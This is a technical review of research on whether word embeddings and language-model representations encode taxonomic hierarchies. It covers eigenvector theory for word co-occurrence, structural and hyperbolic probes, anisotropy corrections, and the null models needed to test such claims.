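*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's training objective with a close approximation that can be solved exactly. Under this objective, training makes the inner product of the vectors for words i and j match M(i, j) as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The components of the trained vectors correspond to the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue determines how far the vectors spread along its component. On Wikipedia, the approximate version learned much the same components as word2vec. One can therefore predict the components from M without training a model.

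Nava and Wyart make two assumptions about M. The first is that its value for two nouns depends only on their distance d in WordNet, apart from noise that the theory ignores, so that M(i, j) = f(d). The second is that f is positive and falls as the distance grows. To check this, they removed every word from English Wikipedia that WordNet doesn't list as a noun, and counted pairs up to 16 words apart, with more weight for closer pairs. They then averaged M over 5,000 sampled pairs at each distance from 0 to 6. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve was

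f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 d)

Converted back into frequencies, these values mean that nouns one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. The factor falls to about 1.2 at two links and 1.01 at four. The decline also appears among pairs whose closest shared ancestor is at the same depth, so it isn't just an effect of how general that ancestor is.

### Why symmetry fixes the components

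The theorems cover perfect binary trees, in which every node above the lowest level has two children. The seven-node taxonomy from the first section is one. Its matrix M follows from its table of distances, with f(0) = 1.967, f(1) = 0.572, f(2) = 0.166, f(3) = 0.048 and f(4) = 0.014.

Swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves all the distances in this tree unchanged, because every other word is equally far from both. Suppose a pattern assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the rest. Multiplying it by M gives f(1) − f(1) = 0 for "animal" and f(4) − f(4) = 0 for "flower". The terms cancel in the same way for every word except "bird", which gets f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and "fish", which gets −1.80. The result is 1.80 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector of M with an eigenvalue of 1.80. The corresponding pattern for "flower" and "tree" has the same eigenvalue.

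The split between animals and plants works similarly, but it involves two levels. Assign a to "animal", b to "bird" and "fish", the negatives of these numbers to the plant words, and 0 to "organism". Multiplying by M turns a and b into

new a = [f(0) − f(2)] a + 2 [f(1) − f(3)] b = 1.80a + 1.05b

new b = [f(1) − f(3)] a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] b = 0.52a + 2.11b

If a = 1.15 and b = 1, both numbers grow by a factor of 2.71, which is the eigenvalue of this split. The remaining eigenvalues follow in the same way (own calculation):

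| Eigenvalue | What the component separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Animals from plants |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 1.73 | General from specific words |
| 1.20 | "Animal" from its two children, with the signs reversed for plants |
| 1.06 | The middle level from the other two |

Nava and Wyart's first theorem states that the eigenvectors of any perfect binary tree can be chosen to fall into two kinds. The first kind varies only with depth. Each eigenvector of the second kind has opposite signs on the two sides of a single fork and is zero everywhere else. The theorem requires only that M depends on distance, because the rest follows from the tree's symmetry.

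The second theorem orders these eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a component in which all words have the same sign, as happens with any matrix whose entries are all positive. The leading split at a higher fork always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading split at a lower one, because a taller branch contains the same pattern as a shorter one plus an extra level, which can't reduce the largest eigenvalue. With the fitted curve, the broadest split in a tree of 15 nodes has an eigenvalue of 3.36, the next two splits each have 2.71, and the last four each have 1.80.

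Noise affects some of these components more than others. Nava and Wyart cite a standard result that a component, or a group of tied components, is stable as long as the noise is small compared with the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues. In the seven-node tree, the eigenvalue for the animal–plant split is 0.91 above those for the leaf splits. Those are only 0.07 above the eigenvalue for the component that separates general from specific words, so noise in real data could easily mix the leaf splits with that component. The exact result also requires all nodes at the same level to have the same number of children, which isn't true of WordNet as a whole.

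### Tests on word counts and on Gemma

For their tests, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, each with one assigned WordNet sense. From these they drew perfect binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the root. They found 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition", with enough descendants for such a tree, and used up to 5,000 trees for each root.

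For each tree they computed a *Gram matrix*, the table of inner products between all pairs of its word vectors, and compared its leading eigenvectors with those of the theoretical matrix. Components with equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so comparing them one at a time would be unreliable. The comparison therefore uses the whole space that the first k eigenvectors span:

g(k) = (1/k) Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)², with the sum over all i and j from 1 to k

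where the u are the eigenvectors from the data and the v those from the theory. The measure is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for random ones.

The comparison used word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The word2vec vectors came directly from the eigenvectors of M with the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues. Testing them is partly circular, because the theoretical matrix is a smoothed version of the same word counts. In effect, the test checks whether individual word pairs stay close enough to the average curve for the pattern to still appear. Gemma-2B provides a more independent test, because it learned its vectors by predicting the next token, while the curve came from Wikipedia counts. The alignment was well above the baselines for both.

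In their main test on Gemma, Nava and Wyart whitened the vectors with the mean and covariance of the full vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, this avoids the equal distances that result from whitening a small set by its own covariance. The alignment was similarly clear when they only centred the vectors. Whitening therefore neither creates the hierarchy nor destroys it, at least when the covariance comes from the whole vocabulary.

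### Why the baselines keep the anisotropy

A score far above k/15 is not enough to establish a hierarchy, because a common offset could also produce it. If a large offset dominates a set of vectors, the first eigenvector of their Gram matrix assigns nearly the same number to every word. The entries of the first theoretical eigenvector also all have the same sign. For the seven-node tree, the match between the two gives g(1) = 0.94, while a random direction would average 0.14 (own calculation).

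Nava and Wyart solved this problem with a shuffled baseline, in which they gave each word the vector of a randomly chosen other word and repeated the comparison with the same trees. Shuffling doesn't alter the vectors, so the vocabulary keeps its mean vector, covariance matrix and distribution of cosines. Any alignment that comes from an offset or a dominant dimension shared by the whole vocabulary therefore also appears in the shuffled data. The difference between the real and shuffled curves shows what the matching of words to vectors contributes.

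However, this shuffle changes which 15 vectors are in each tree. The real vectors belong to related words, which may share a direction that 15 random words lack. A second baseline therefore kept each tree's vectors and only rearranged them among its 15 positions. Rearranging them doesn't change the eigenvalues of the tree's Gram matrix or its anisotropy by any of the measures in this reference. The real arrangement still aligned better with the theory than the rearranged ones for both word2vec and Gemma.

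Both shuffles also break any link between a word's depth and its frequency. If general nouns are more common than specific ones, and frequency affects the vectors, then frequency could produce some of the alignment through the components that vary only with depth. Shuffling words only among positions at the same depth would control for this. Frequency is less likely to explain the splits, because sibling branches would have to differ in frequency too.

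### How far the result extends

Using smaller trees, with two levels below the root, raised the number of usable root words from 21 to 144, and the trees for most of these roots beat the rearrangement baseline. The tests are not independent, because one root can be a descendant of another and all the trees for a given root share at least that word. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law made little difference. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the order of the leading splits doesn't depend on the exact curve.

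The evidence from language models comes mainly from the fixed output (unembedding) vectors of one small model. Nava and Wyart also tested hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using short prompts such as "Animal" or "Cat". These hidden states aligned with the theory better than the baselines did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors, possibly because the prompts place the word at or near the start of the text, where massive activations tend to occur. Repeating the test with the word in the middle of ordinary sentences would check this explanation. It would also show whether the pattern holds when context affects the vector, which matters for any claim about how a model processes text.

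The choice of words limits the result too. The selection gives each noun a single WordNet sense, but some nouns have other meanings in text, such as "plant", which can also mean a factory. The selection also excludes verbs, names, phrases and all words that Gemma splits into several tokens.

Some evidence from another family of models suggests that unembedding vectors reflect WordNet. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy on held-out words rose from 0.499 before the model was trained (chance is 0.5) to 0.874 at the end of its training. This was higher than the accuracy of probes given only information such as a token's frequency, its number of characters and the length of its vector. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog"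 on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median only to 0.841. But the categories are all broad, so the result doesn't test whether finer branches follow coarser ones.

### Two consequences for corrections

The theory has two consequences for anisotropy. Both are inferences from the mathematics, not results that Nava and Wyart report.

A hierarchy can itself produce a common offset. In the leading eigenvector, "organism" has a value of 0.48, "animal" and "plant" have 0.47, and the four leaves have 0.28. All these values are positive, so the words share a direction, and the average cosine similarity between different words is 0.12. An offset within a group of related words is therefore not necessarily an artefact.

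This offset is small and shrinks as the tree grows. The mean cosine is 0.06 for 15 nodes and about 0.001 for 1,023, because most pairs in a large tree are far apart. M also can't be positive for every pair of words in the vocabulary. If every pair occurred together more often than chance predicts, the values of P(i, j) would sum to more than those of P(i)P(j), but both sum to 1. So the mechanism can give related words a shared position relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but it is far too weak to explain the narrow cones of hidden states that Ethayarajh found.

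Centring, which subtracts the average vector of the seven words, leaves the splits in this kind of hierarchy and their eigenvalues unchanged, because the values for the two sides of each split component cancel. But it removes the offset, so the animal–plant split now comes first, with an eigenvalue of 2.71, followed by a component for depth (1.81) and the two leaf splits (1.80 each).

The second consequence is that removing top components can delete the broadest branches. If we centre the vectors of the seven words and remove a single component, as in all-but-the-top, the animal–plant split is the one that goes:

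| Distance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bird to fish | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Bird to flower | 1.98 | 1.51 |

"Bird" ends up closer to "flower" than to "fish". The same reversal occurred in the earlier four-leaf example, but here the distances come from a curve fitted to real word counts, and they initially differ by only 4%. Sibling words share so little that a hierarchy can be clear in the leading components but hardly visible in the distances.

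The risk of erasing a taxonomy by removing principal components depends on which words the components were computed from. Components of the whole vocabulary may have little to do with any single taxonomy. Karkada and colleagues found in 2025 that the top components of their word vectors represent broad topics of Wikipedia articles. In Godoy Ortiz's study, removing the top components made a hierarchy easier to see. Before removing components, researchers can estimate the direction between two broad branches, such as animals and plants, and calculate how much of its squared length lies in the components they plan to remove. If the share is large, removing them will erase part of what the researchers want to test.

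### Real in the data and used by the model

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry of concepts in language models can be explained without a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Their best argument is that vectors calculated from the fitted curve, without a transformer, also pass the main test of Park and colleagues. The vector for a parent concept is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, even with separate samples of words for each concept. Since word counts alone can produce this pattern, it is not evidence that the model has a special way of handling categories.

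Similar arguments explain other patterns. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They derive from this symmetry that the vectors for the months should form a circle, and they find circles in both word vectors and language models. The circle remained in word vectors even after they deleted all the counts of months occurring together. They attribute this to the many other words that follow the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach", which determine each month's position. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that analogies such as "king is to man as queen is to woman" also survive the removal of the word pairs involved.

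If taxonomies behave the same way, the animal–plant split would reflect thousands of other words that occur near animal words or plant words, rather than how often "bird" and "animal" occur near each other. Deleting all the counts for pairs of words within a taxonomy and rebuilding the vectors would test this.

The argument is weaker for transformers than for word2vec because Gemma was trained to predict the next token from a long context, rather than to match the frequencies of word pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) may help connect the two, since it argues that next-token training also turns concepts into principal components of the training text's statistics. But Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers train. The match with Gemma's vectors is evidence that the two have a common source, but it isn't a derivation of one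 from the other.

Their claim that this geometry may be useful but "is not driven by" its function also goes further than the evidence. They show that word counts are enough to produce the pattern, which doesn't rule out a second cause in Gemma, such as training that strengthens the pattern because it helps prediction. An origin in word counts also doesn't make the hierarchy an artefact. Animal words occur near one another because texts discuss animals together, so the counts contain real information about meaning, unlike the right angles that categories of random words produce.

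A model can also come to use a pattern, however the pattern arose. Karkada and colleagues treat how geometry arises and how a model uses it as separate questions, and cite work in which language models use circular arrangements for calculations such as finding the month five months after November. Nava and Wyart's tests compare vectors without changing anything in the model, so they don't test whether it uses taxonomic patterns in a similar way.

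Information can also be present in a model before it affects the output. He et al. examined early checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". After 512 training steps, a probe on the hidden states classified the subject as singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model still chose between the two verbs at chance level.

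Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing that direction and measuring the effect on the model's output. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues decomposed the unembedding vectors into directions and selected the eight that contributed most to the choice of verb. Removing these eight lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, whereas accuracy was 0.931 after removing random directions with similar properties. For a taxonomy, researchers could remove the direction that separates animals from plants from the hidden states and ask the model whether an owl is an animal. If the answers got worse, and removing an equally large but unrelated direction did not have this effect, this would be evidence that the model relies on that branch of the hierarchy.

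## Testing for trees with trained probes

The tests so far use the vectors as they are or apply the same correction to any data. A trained probe instead learns a linear map to fit the vectors to a known tree. This map can ignore a common offset and shrink dominant dimensions, so anisotropy is less likely to produce a false tree. The main risk is that the probe learns the tree from its training examples instead of finding it in the hidden states.

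### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the standard probe for parse trees. For two words with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

They fit the matrix B so that these numbers come as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the parse tree. They use squared distances, which can match any tree exactly, because these worked better in practice.

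Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on news sentences with known parse trees and tested it on new ones. For each test sentence, they built a minimum spanning tree from the predicted distances and counted how many of its links were in the real parse tree. They also calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

| Vectors | Correct links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next (no vectors) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
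| ELMo input layer, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline, because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. The trained models identify 17 to 23 percentage points more of the links correctly than it does. A map to 64 or 128 dimensions was enough, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024.

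These scores don't show that the predicted distances are path lengths in a tree, because a spanning tree exists for any input and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors.

### What anisotropy can still affect

A common offset cancels in hᵢ − hⱼ, so it can't affect the distance probe. Dominant dimensions don't limit the fit either. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, the probe BA⁻¹ gives the same distances as B gave on the original states. Standardising, or whitening with nonzero eigenvalues, therefore leaves the best possible fit unchanged, though it can make that fit easier to find. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) standardises hidden states before fitting a 64-dimensional probe. Removing top components is not invertible, so it can lower the score.

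Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe that predicts a word's depth in the parse tree from |Bh|². The offset doesn't cancel here, and it can help. Suppose words are arranged by depth along one direction, with the root at −2 and the deepest words at 2. Squaring gives both ends the same value, 4. With an offset of 2, the positions run from 0 to 4 and their squares from 0 to 16, so the squares increase with depth. Centring could therefore make a depth probe worse without removing any information about the tree.

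### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe can fit almost any tree to a single sentence. The hidden states of 25 words in 1,024 dimensions are usually linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any 25 points, including points whose squared distances match a wrong parse. Only success on new sentences is evidence about the hidden states. The probe can't feasibly memorise all the distances in a large training set, because BᵀB has 524,800 free entries and about 1,750 sentences of 25 words already contain that many word pairs. But it could still learn how individual words usually attach, such as "the" to a nearby noun.

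Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn about individual words. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can solve it only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

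| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parse links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parse links | Small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network was barely better than the linear probe at tagging parts of speech, but much better at memorising random labels. For parse links, the network did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 hardly changed its part-of-speech accuracy (97.0) but lowered its control accuracy to 64.0, which is a reason to prefer low-rank probes.

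Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. For parts of speech, probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. Control accuracy also depends on how clearly the hidden states identify words, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states.

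These numbers don't directly measure the structural probe. The control task for parse links randomly attaches each word to itself, the first word or the last word. The resulting links generally don't form a tree, so there are no path lengths for the structural probe to learn.

A control should also preserve the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from outside parsing, with probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched in. Earlier positions work more often, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so position alone can't explain their success. For parse trees, we could shuffle the trees among sentences of equal length, which would preserve the usual links between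 positions but not the trees' relation to the words.

### Sentences without meaning

A probe could also predict the parse from the words' meanings. In "The chef cooked the meal", the meanings of "chef", "cooked" and "meal" suggest which words belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences, then replaced many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words. The invented words had the right grammatical endings, so the parse trees stayed the same.

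All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. The structural probe's lead in rank correlation over a "majority" baseline, which ignores the words and returns the most common links for a sentence of that length, fell from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. With GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. A second type of probe, trained to get the links right, lost 15.4 percentage points on average, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used word vectors and positions without context.

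The small lead of 0.078 on ordinary sentences matters as much as the decline. Much of the rank correlation comes from typical sentence shapes, which a baseline can learn without hidden states.

The decline may have occurred because the probe relied on meaning, or because the invented words produced hidden states unlike those in its training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that testing the models fairly would require also training the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether the models encode syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical cues.

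### Probes for concept hierarchies

*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of geometric probe from syntax to speech sounds and meaning, and studies how the structures emerge during training. A probe can memorise a taxonomy more easily than a parse tree, because "bird" has the same place in WordNet in every sentence. The probe therefore needs to be tested on words left out of its training, as with concept vectors.

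Synthetic trees avoid the problem if each exercise gives the nodes new positions. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to find node depth and the distance between pairs of nodes while models work through artificial tree-traversal tasks. Success would be evidence about a tree the model has to use for the task, and wouldn't show that the model's word vectors follow a taxonomy.

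*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues, tests real concepts that may span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". It covers four Llama and Qwen3 models and five domains, each with its own hierarchy. The method has three steps:

1. Use eight examples to estimate a linear map that approximates how the model gets from a child's hidden state ("Osaka") to its parent's at a later layer ("Japan").
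2. Run an approximate inverse of this map on the parent's hidden state to get a concept vector for "part of Japan".
3. Assign each child to the parent whose concept vector has the largest inner product with the child's hidden state.

Sakata and colleagues fit a separate map for each level and domain, and test it on branches they didn't use for fitting. For example, they fit location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and test them on Asia and Africa. They include only relations the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

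They also changed the hidden state by subtracting the vector for the correct parent and adding the vector for another one. An intervention succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear map | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
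| Accuracy, linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, average of children | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Interventions, linear map | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Interventions, average of children | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The linear classifier is a strong baseline because its training data included some of the test branches. Plain averages are a weaker baseline because they don't reduce the influence of dominant dimensions. Comparing the linear map with averages taken after centring and partial whitening would show how much of its advantage comes from correcting anisotropy.

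The accuracy results show that a linear method can often find a concept's parent. But the method treats each level as a separate classification problem, so the results don't show that the distances among concepts form a tree. The method also isn't limited to hierarchical relations. Sakata and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear map linked musicians to their instruments, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet.

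The interventions are stronger evidence because they change what the model predicts, but the results depend on the model and the prompt. In Qwen3 14B, the linear map succeeded in only 12% of interventions on organisms, compared with 15% for plain averages. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not encode the relevant information linearly. With a simpler prompt of the form "X is a Y", plain averages succeeded in 54% of the same kind of interventions, so the low scores are partly due to the prompt.

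### Subspaces and shapes across domains

Sakata and colleagues report that the scores peak when the inverse map has a rank of about 150 to 250, and conclude that hierarchy occupies a low-dimensional subspace. The inverse divides by the map's singular values, so adding directions with small singular values amplifies noise, much as full whitening does. A peak at a moderate rank could therefore occur for any relation. Repeating the calculation for a non-hierarchical relation, such as that between musicians and their instruments, would show whether the peak reflects hierarchy.

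There is better evidence that the subspaces differ between domains. When Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on one domain and used it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The maps' main input directions also overlapped less between domains than within them. As a baseline, two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.04 (160/4,096) by their measure.

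They also claim that the hierarchies have similar shapes in different domains. They compare the shapes using persistent homology, which records how points join into clusters and loops as balls around them grow and overlap. The difference between two hierarchical domains was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from sources such as film reviews.

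This comparison confounds hierarchy with how the points were processed. The points for the hierarchical domains are concept vectors, which Sakata and colleagues obtained with the inverse map, averaged and scaled to length 1. The points for the ordinary nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model. Persistent homology with Euclidean distances depends on scale, so this difference in processing could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. A fairer comparison would use a non-hierarchical relation processed in the same way.

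Their plots of principal components have a similar problem. Concepts within a branch often separate by depth, but each level has its own linear map, so the maps could create some of the separation.

### Hyperbolic probes

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, replaced the structural probe's Euclidean distance with distance in the Poincaré ball. Their probe first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix P, then maps the result into the ball. (A second matrix is redundant in theory, and they include it for numerical stability.) The new probe found more of the correct parse links:

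| Vectors | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo input layer, without context | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the hyperbolic probe is more sensitive to syntax without being better at learning it, since it doesn't improve the result for vectors without context. They suggest that the geometry of BERT's syntax may be closer to hyperbolic than to Euclidean, but say they can't conclude that it is hyperbolic.

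Their depth probe provides a check on how much curvature explains. The standard map into the ball moves a vector v to a point at distance tanh|v| from the centre, measured with an ordinary ruler. The hyperbolic distance from the centre to a point at ruler distance s is 2 artanh(s), so

hyperbolic distance from the centre = 2 artanh(tanh|Ph|) = 2|Ph|

The squared distance is 4|Ph|², which is what a Euclidean depth probe with B = 2P would give. Curvature therefore can't improve the depth probe. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the hyperbolic version identified the root of the sentence more often, for example 91.3% of the time for BERT-base, compared with 88.0% for the Euclidean version. This gain must come from training or from the limit of 64 dimensions. The Euclidean scores in their main table are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published, so the two probes may have been trained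 differently.

Curvature does affect distances between words. Take two points that are both 2 away from the centre:

| Angle between them | Euclidean distance | Hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| 90° | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| 180° | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In hyperbolic space, the shortest path between two points bends toward the centre, as the path between two nodes in a tree passes through a shared ancestor. When Chen and colleagues gradually reduced the curvature to zero, the scores fell to those of the Euclidean probe. This is better evidence that curvature helps predict parse distances.

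But hyperbolic distance may help whether or not BERT's own geometry is hyperbolic. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted a trainable recurrent layer before each probe and gave it vectors without context, so the syntax came from the new layer and not from a pretrained model. The hyperbolic probe found 74.1% of the links and the Euclidean one 68.4%. This advantage of 5.7 percentage points is larger than the 4.4 points for BERT-base without the extra layer under the same training objective.

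Both probes use squared distances, and squared Euclidean distances in 64 dimensions can exactly match the distances in any tree of up to 65 words. The usual argument that trees need hyperbolic space concerns unsquared distances, so it does not settle whether these probes need it. A nonlinear probe that is not hyperbolic, such as the one in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), would help separate the effect of curvature from the effect of a more flexible distance.

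### Late layers of a reasoning model

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports a much larger gap. It compares a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained to reason step by step. The author's own account, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives the details. Five-dimensional probes predicted differences in reasoning depth on 1,000 logic problems with one to five steps. The rank correlations at layer 27 were:

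| Model | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.967 |

In DeepSeek-R1, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21, then 0.842 at layer 23, 0.906 at layer 25 and 0.488 at layer 27. The author attributes the decline to compression, arguing that Euclidean distances became less informative as the participation ratio fell from 45.5 at layer 25 to 25.8 at layer 27. But another isotropy score rose about twentyfold over the same layers, so whether the vectors became less evenly spread depends on the measure. Even if they did, a trained linear map can undo unequal variances as long as the information is still there, and the hyperbolic probe's score suggests that it is.

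The reasoning problems form chains without branches, so the target distances lie on a line. The author argues that both geometries can represent a line exactly, so the hyperbolic probe's advantage must come from the model's representations. But if the hyperbolic probe starts with a linear map, as Chen and colleagues' does, distances along a line through the centre are twice the Euclidean distances before the mapping into hyperbolic space. A Euclidean probe could reproduce any hyperbolic solution of this kind, so the Euclidean probe's failure could come from training or scale.

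Outliers are one possible cause, since the training objective squares the errors. Suppose a map places nine of ten hidden states correctly, with every pair 3 apart, but puts the tenth 300 away from the others instead of 3. If training could only rescale the map, the best fit would multiply all distances by about 0.01, leaving the nine correct states about 0.03 apart. A better linear map might remove the outlier's direction, but training may not find it.

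In exact arithmetic, the hyperbolic map always places a point 2|Ph| from the centre, so it wouldn't shrink the outlier's distance. In practice, code often keeps points slightly inside the edge of the ball to avoid numerical errors. If the limit is 0.99999 of the radius in a standard ball, no point can be more than about 12.2 from the centre. Hidden states with lengths in the hundreds could easily reach this limit, and the distances between them would then depend mostly on their directions, much as in a Euclidean probe after length normalisation. The author also used Maximum Distance Rescaling for numerical stability, which could have a similar effect.

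We could test this explanation by training a Euclidean probe on length-normalised hidden states with the same rescaling. If it also scored about 0.97 at layer 27, the original gap would be due to scale or outliers. If it stayed near 0.49, we could set the hyperbolic probe's curvature close to zero and keep its other settings. A drop in the hyperbolic probe's score would point to curvature as the cause of the gap. Problems with branching proofs would better test whether curvature captures a hierarchy. We should also match these problems for length, because problems with more steps usually take more text.

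### A tree in a small part of the space

A successful probe shows that a tree can be recovered from some subspace, but that subspace may contribute very little to the overall geometry. Suppose hidden states have 1,000 structureless coordinates, each with a variance of 1, plus three coordinates that hold the four-leaf taxonomy from earlier, in which bird is 2 from fish and 4 from flower. The taxonomy accounts for 0.4% of the variance. It makes the squared distance from bird to flower 12 larger than the one from bird to fish, but the other coordinates add noise to squared distances with a standard deviation of 89. The raw distances would hardly reveal the taxonomy, yet a probe that keeps only the last three coordinates would recover it exactly.

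Another subspace of the same hidden states could contain a parse tree, and a third the order of the words. None of these would make the whole space tree-shaped. Hewitt writes in a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that distances between whole vectors may not reflect syntax, because hidden states have to encode much else. He adds that a probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract.

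Researchers could therefore report the probe's accuracy along with the share of the hidden states' variance that lies in its subspace. A small share would explain how a probe can succeed on hidden states that fail the four-point test. The tree could still be important to the model, since a direction with little variance can have a large effect on the output.

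## Choosing a comparison that keeps the anisotropy but not the hierarchy

All the tests so far can suggest a hierarchy in data that has none. Correcting for anisotropy changes the score but doesn't show what the score would be without a hierarchy, and whitening can make random vectors fit a tree perfectly. Researchers therefore need to run the same calculation on a null model, which is comparison data without the structure under test. A good null model keeps everything else that could have produced the result, including the common offset and the dominant dimensions.

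### Six null models

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and dimensions | All anisotropy and structure | The vectors are not an even cloud |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Offset, variances, participation ratio | Clusters, outliers, labels | The vectors have some further structure |
| Shuffled labels | Every vector | The match between words and vectors | The labels fit the geometry |
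| Random nested categories | Every vector, category sizes, set inclusion | Shared meaning within categories | The result depends on real categories |
| Randomly initialised model | Architecture and input text | Everything learned, including learned anisotropy | Training produced the effect |
| Data matched for frequency and length | Each category's mix of common and rare words, and of long and short vectors | Any other link between words and categories | Frequency and length don't explain the effect |

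The isotropic Gaussian is the weakest of these, because almost any set of hidden states differs from an even cloud. The matched Gaussian is a better choice for the four-point delta. With the mean μ and the matrices U and Λ from the whitening formula, each artificial point is

x = μ + U Λ^(1/2) z

where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Shuffling labels is no use for delta, which doesn't depend on the labels.

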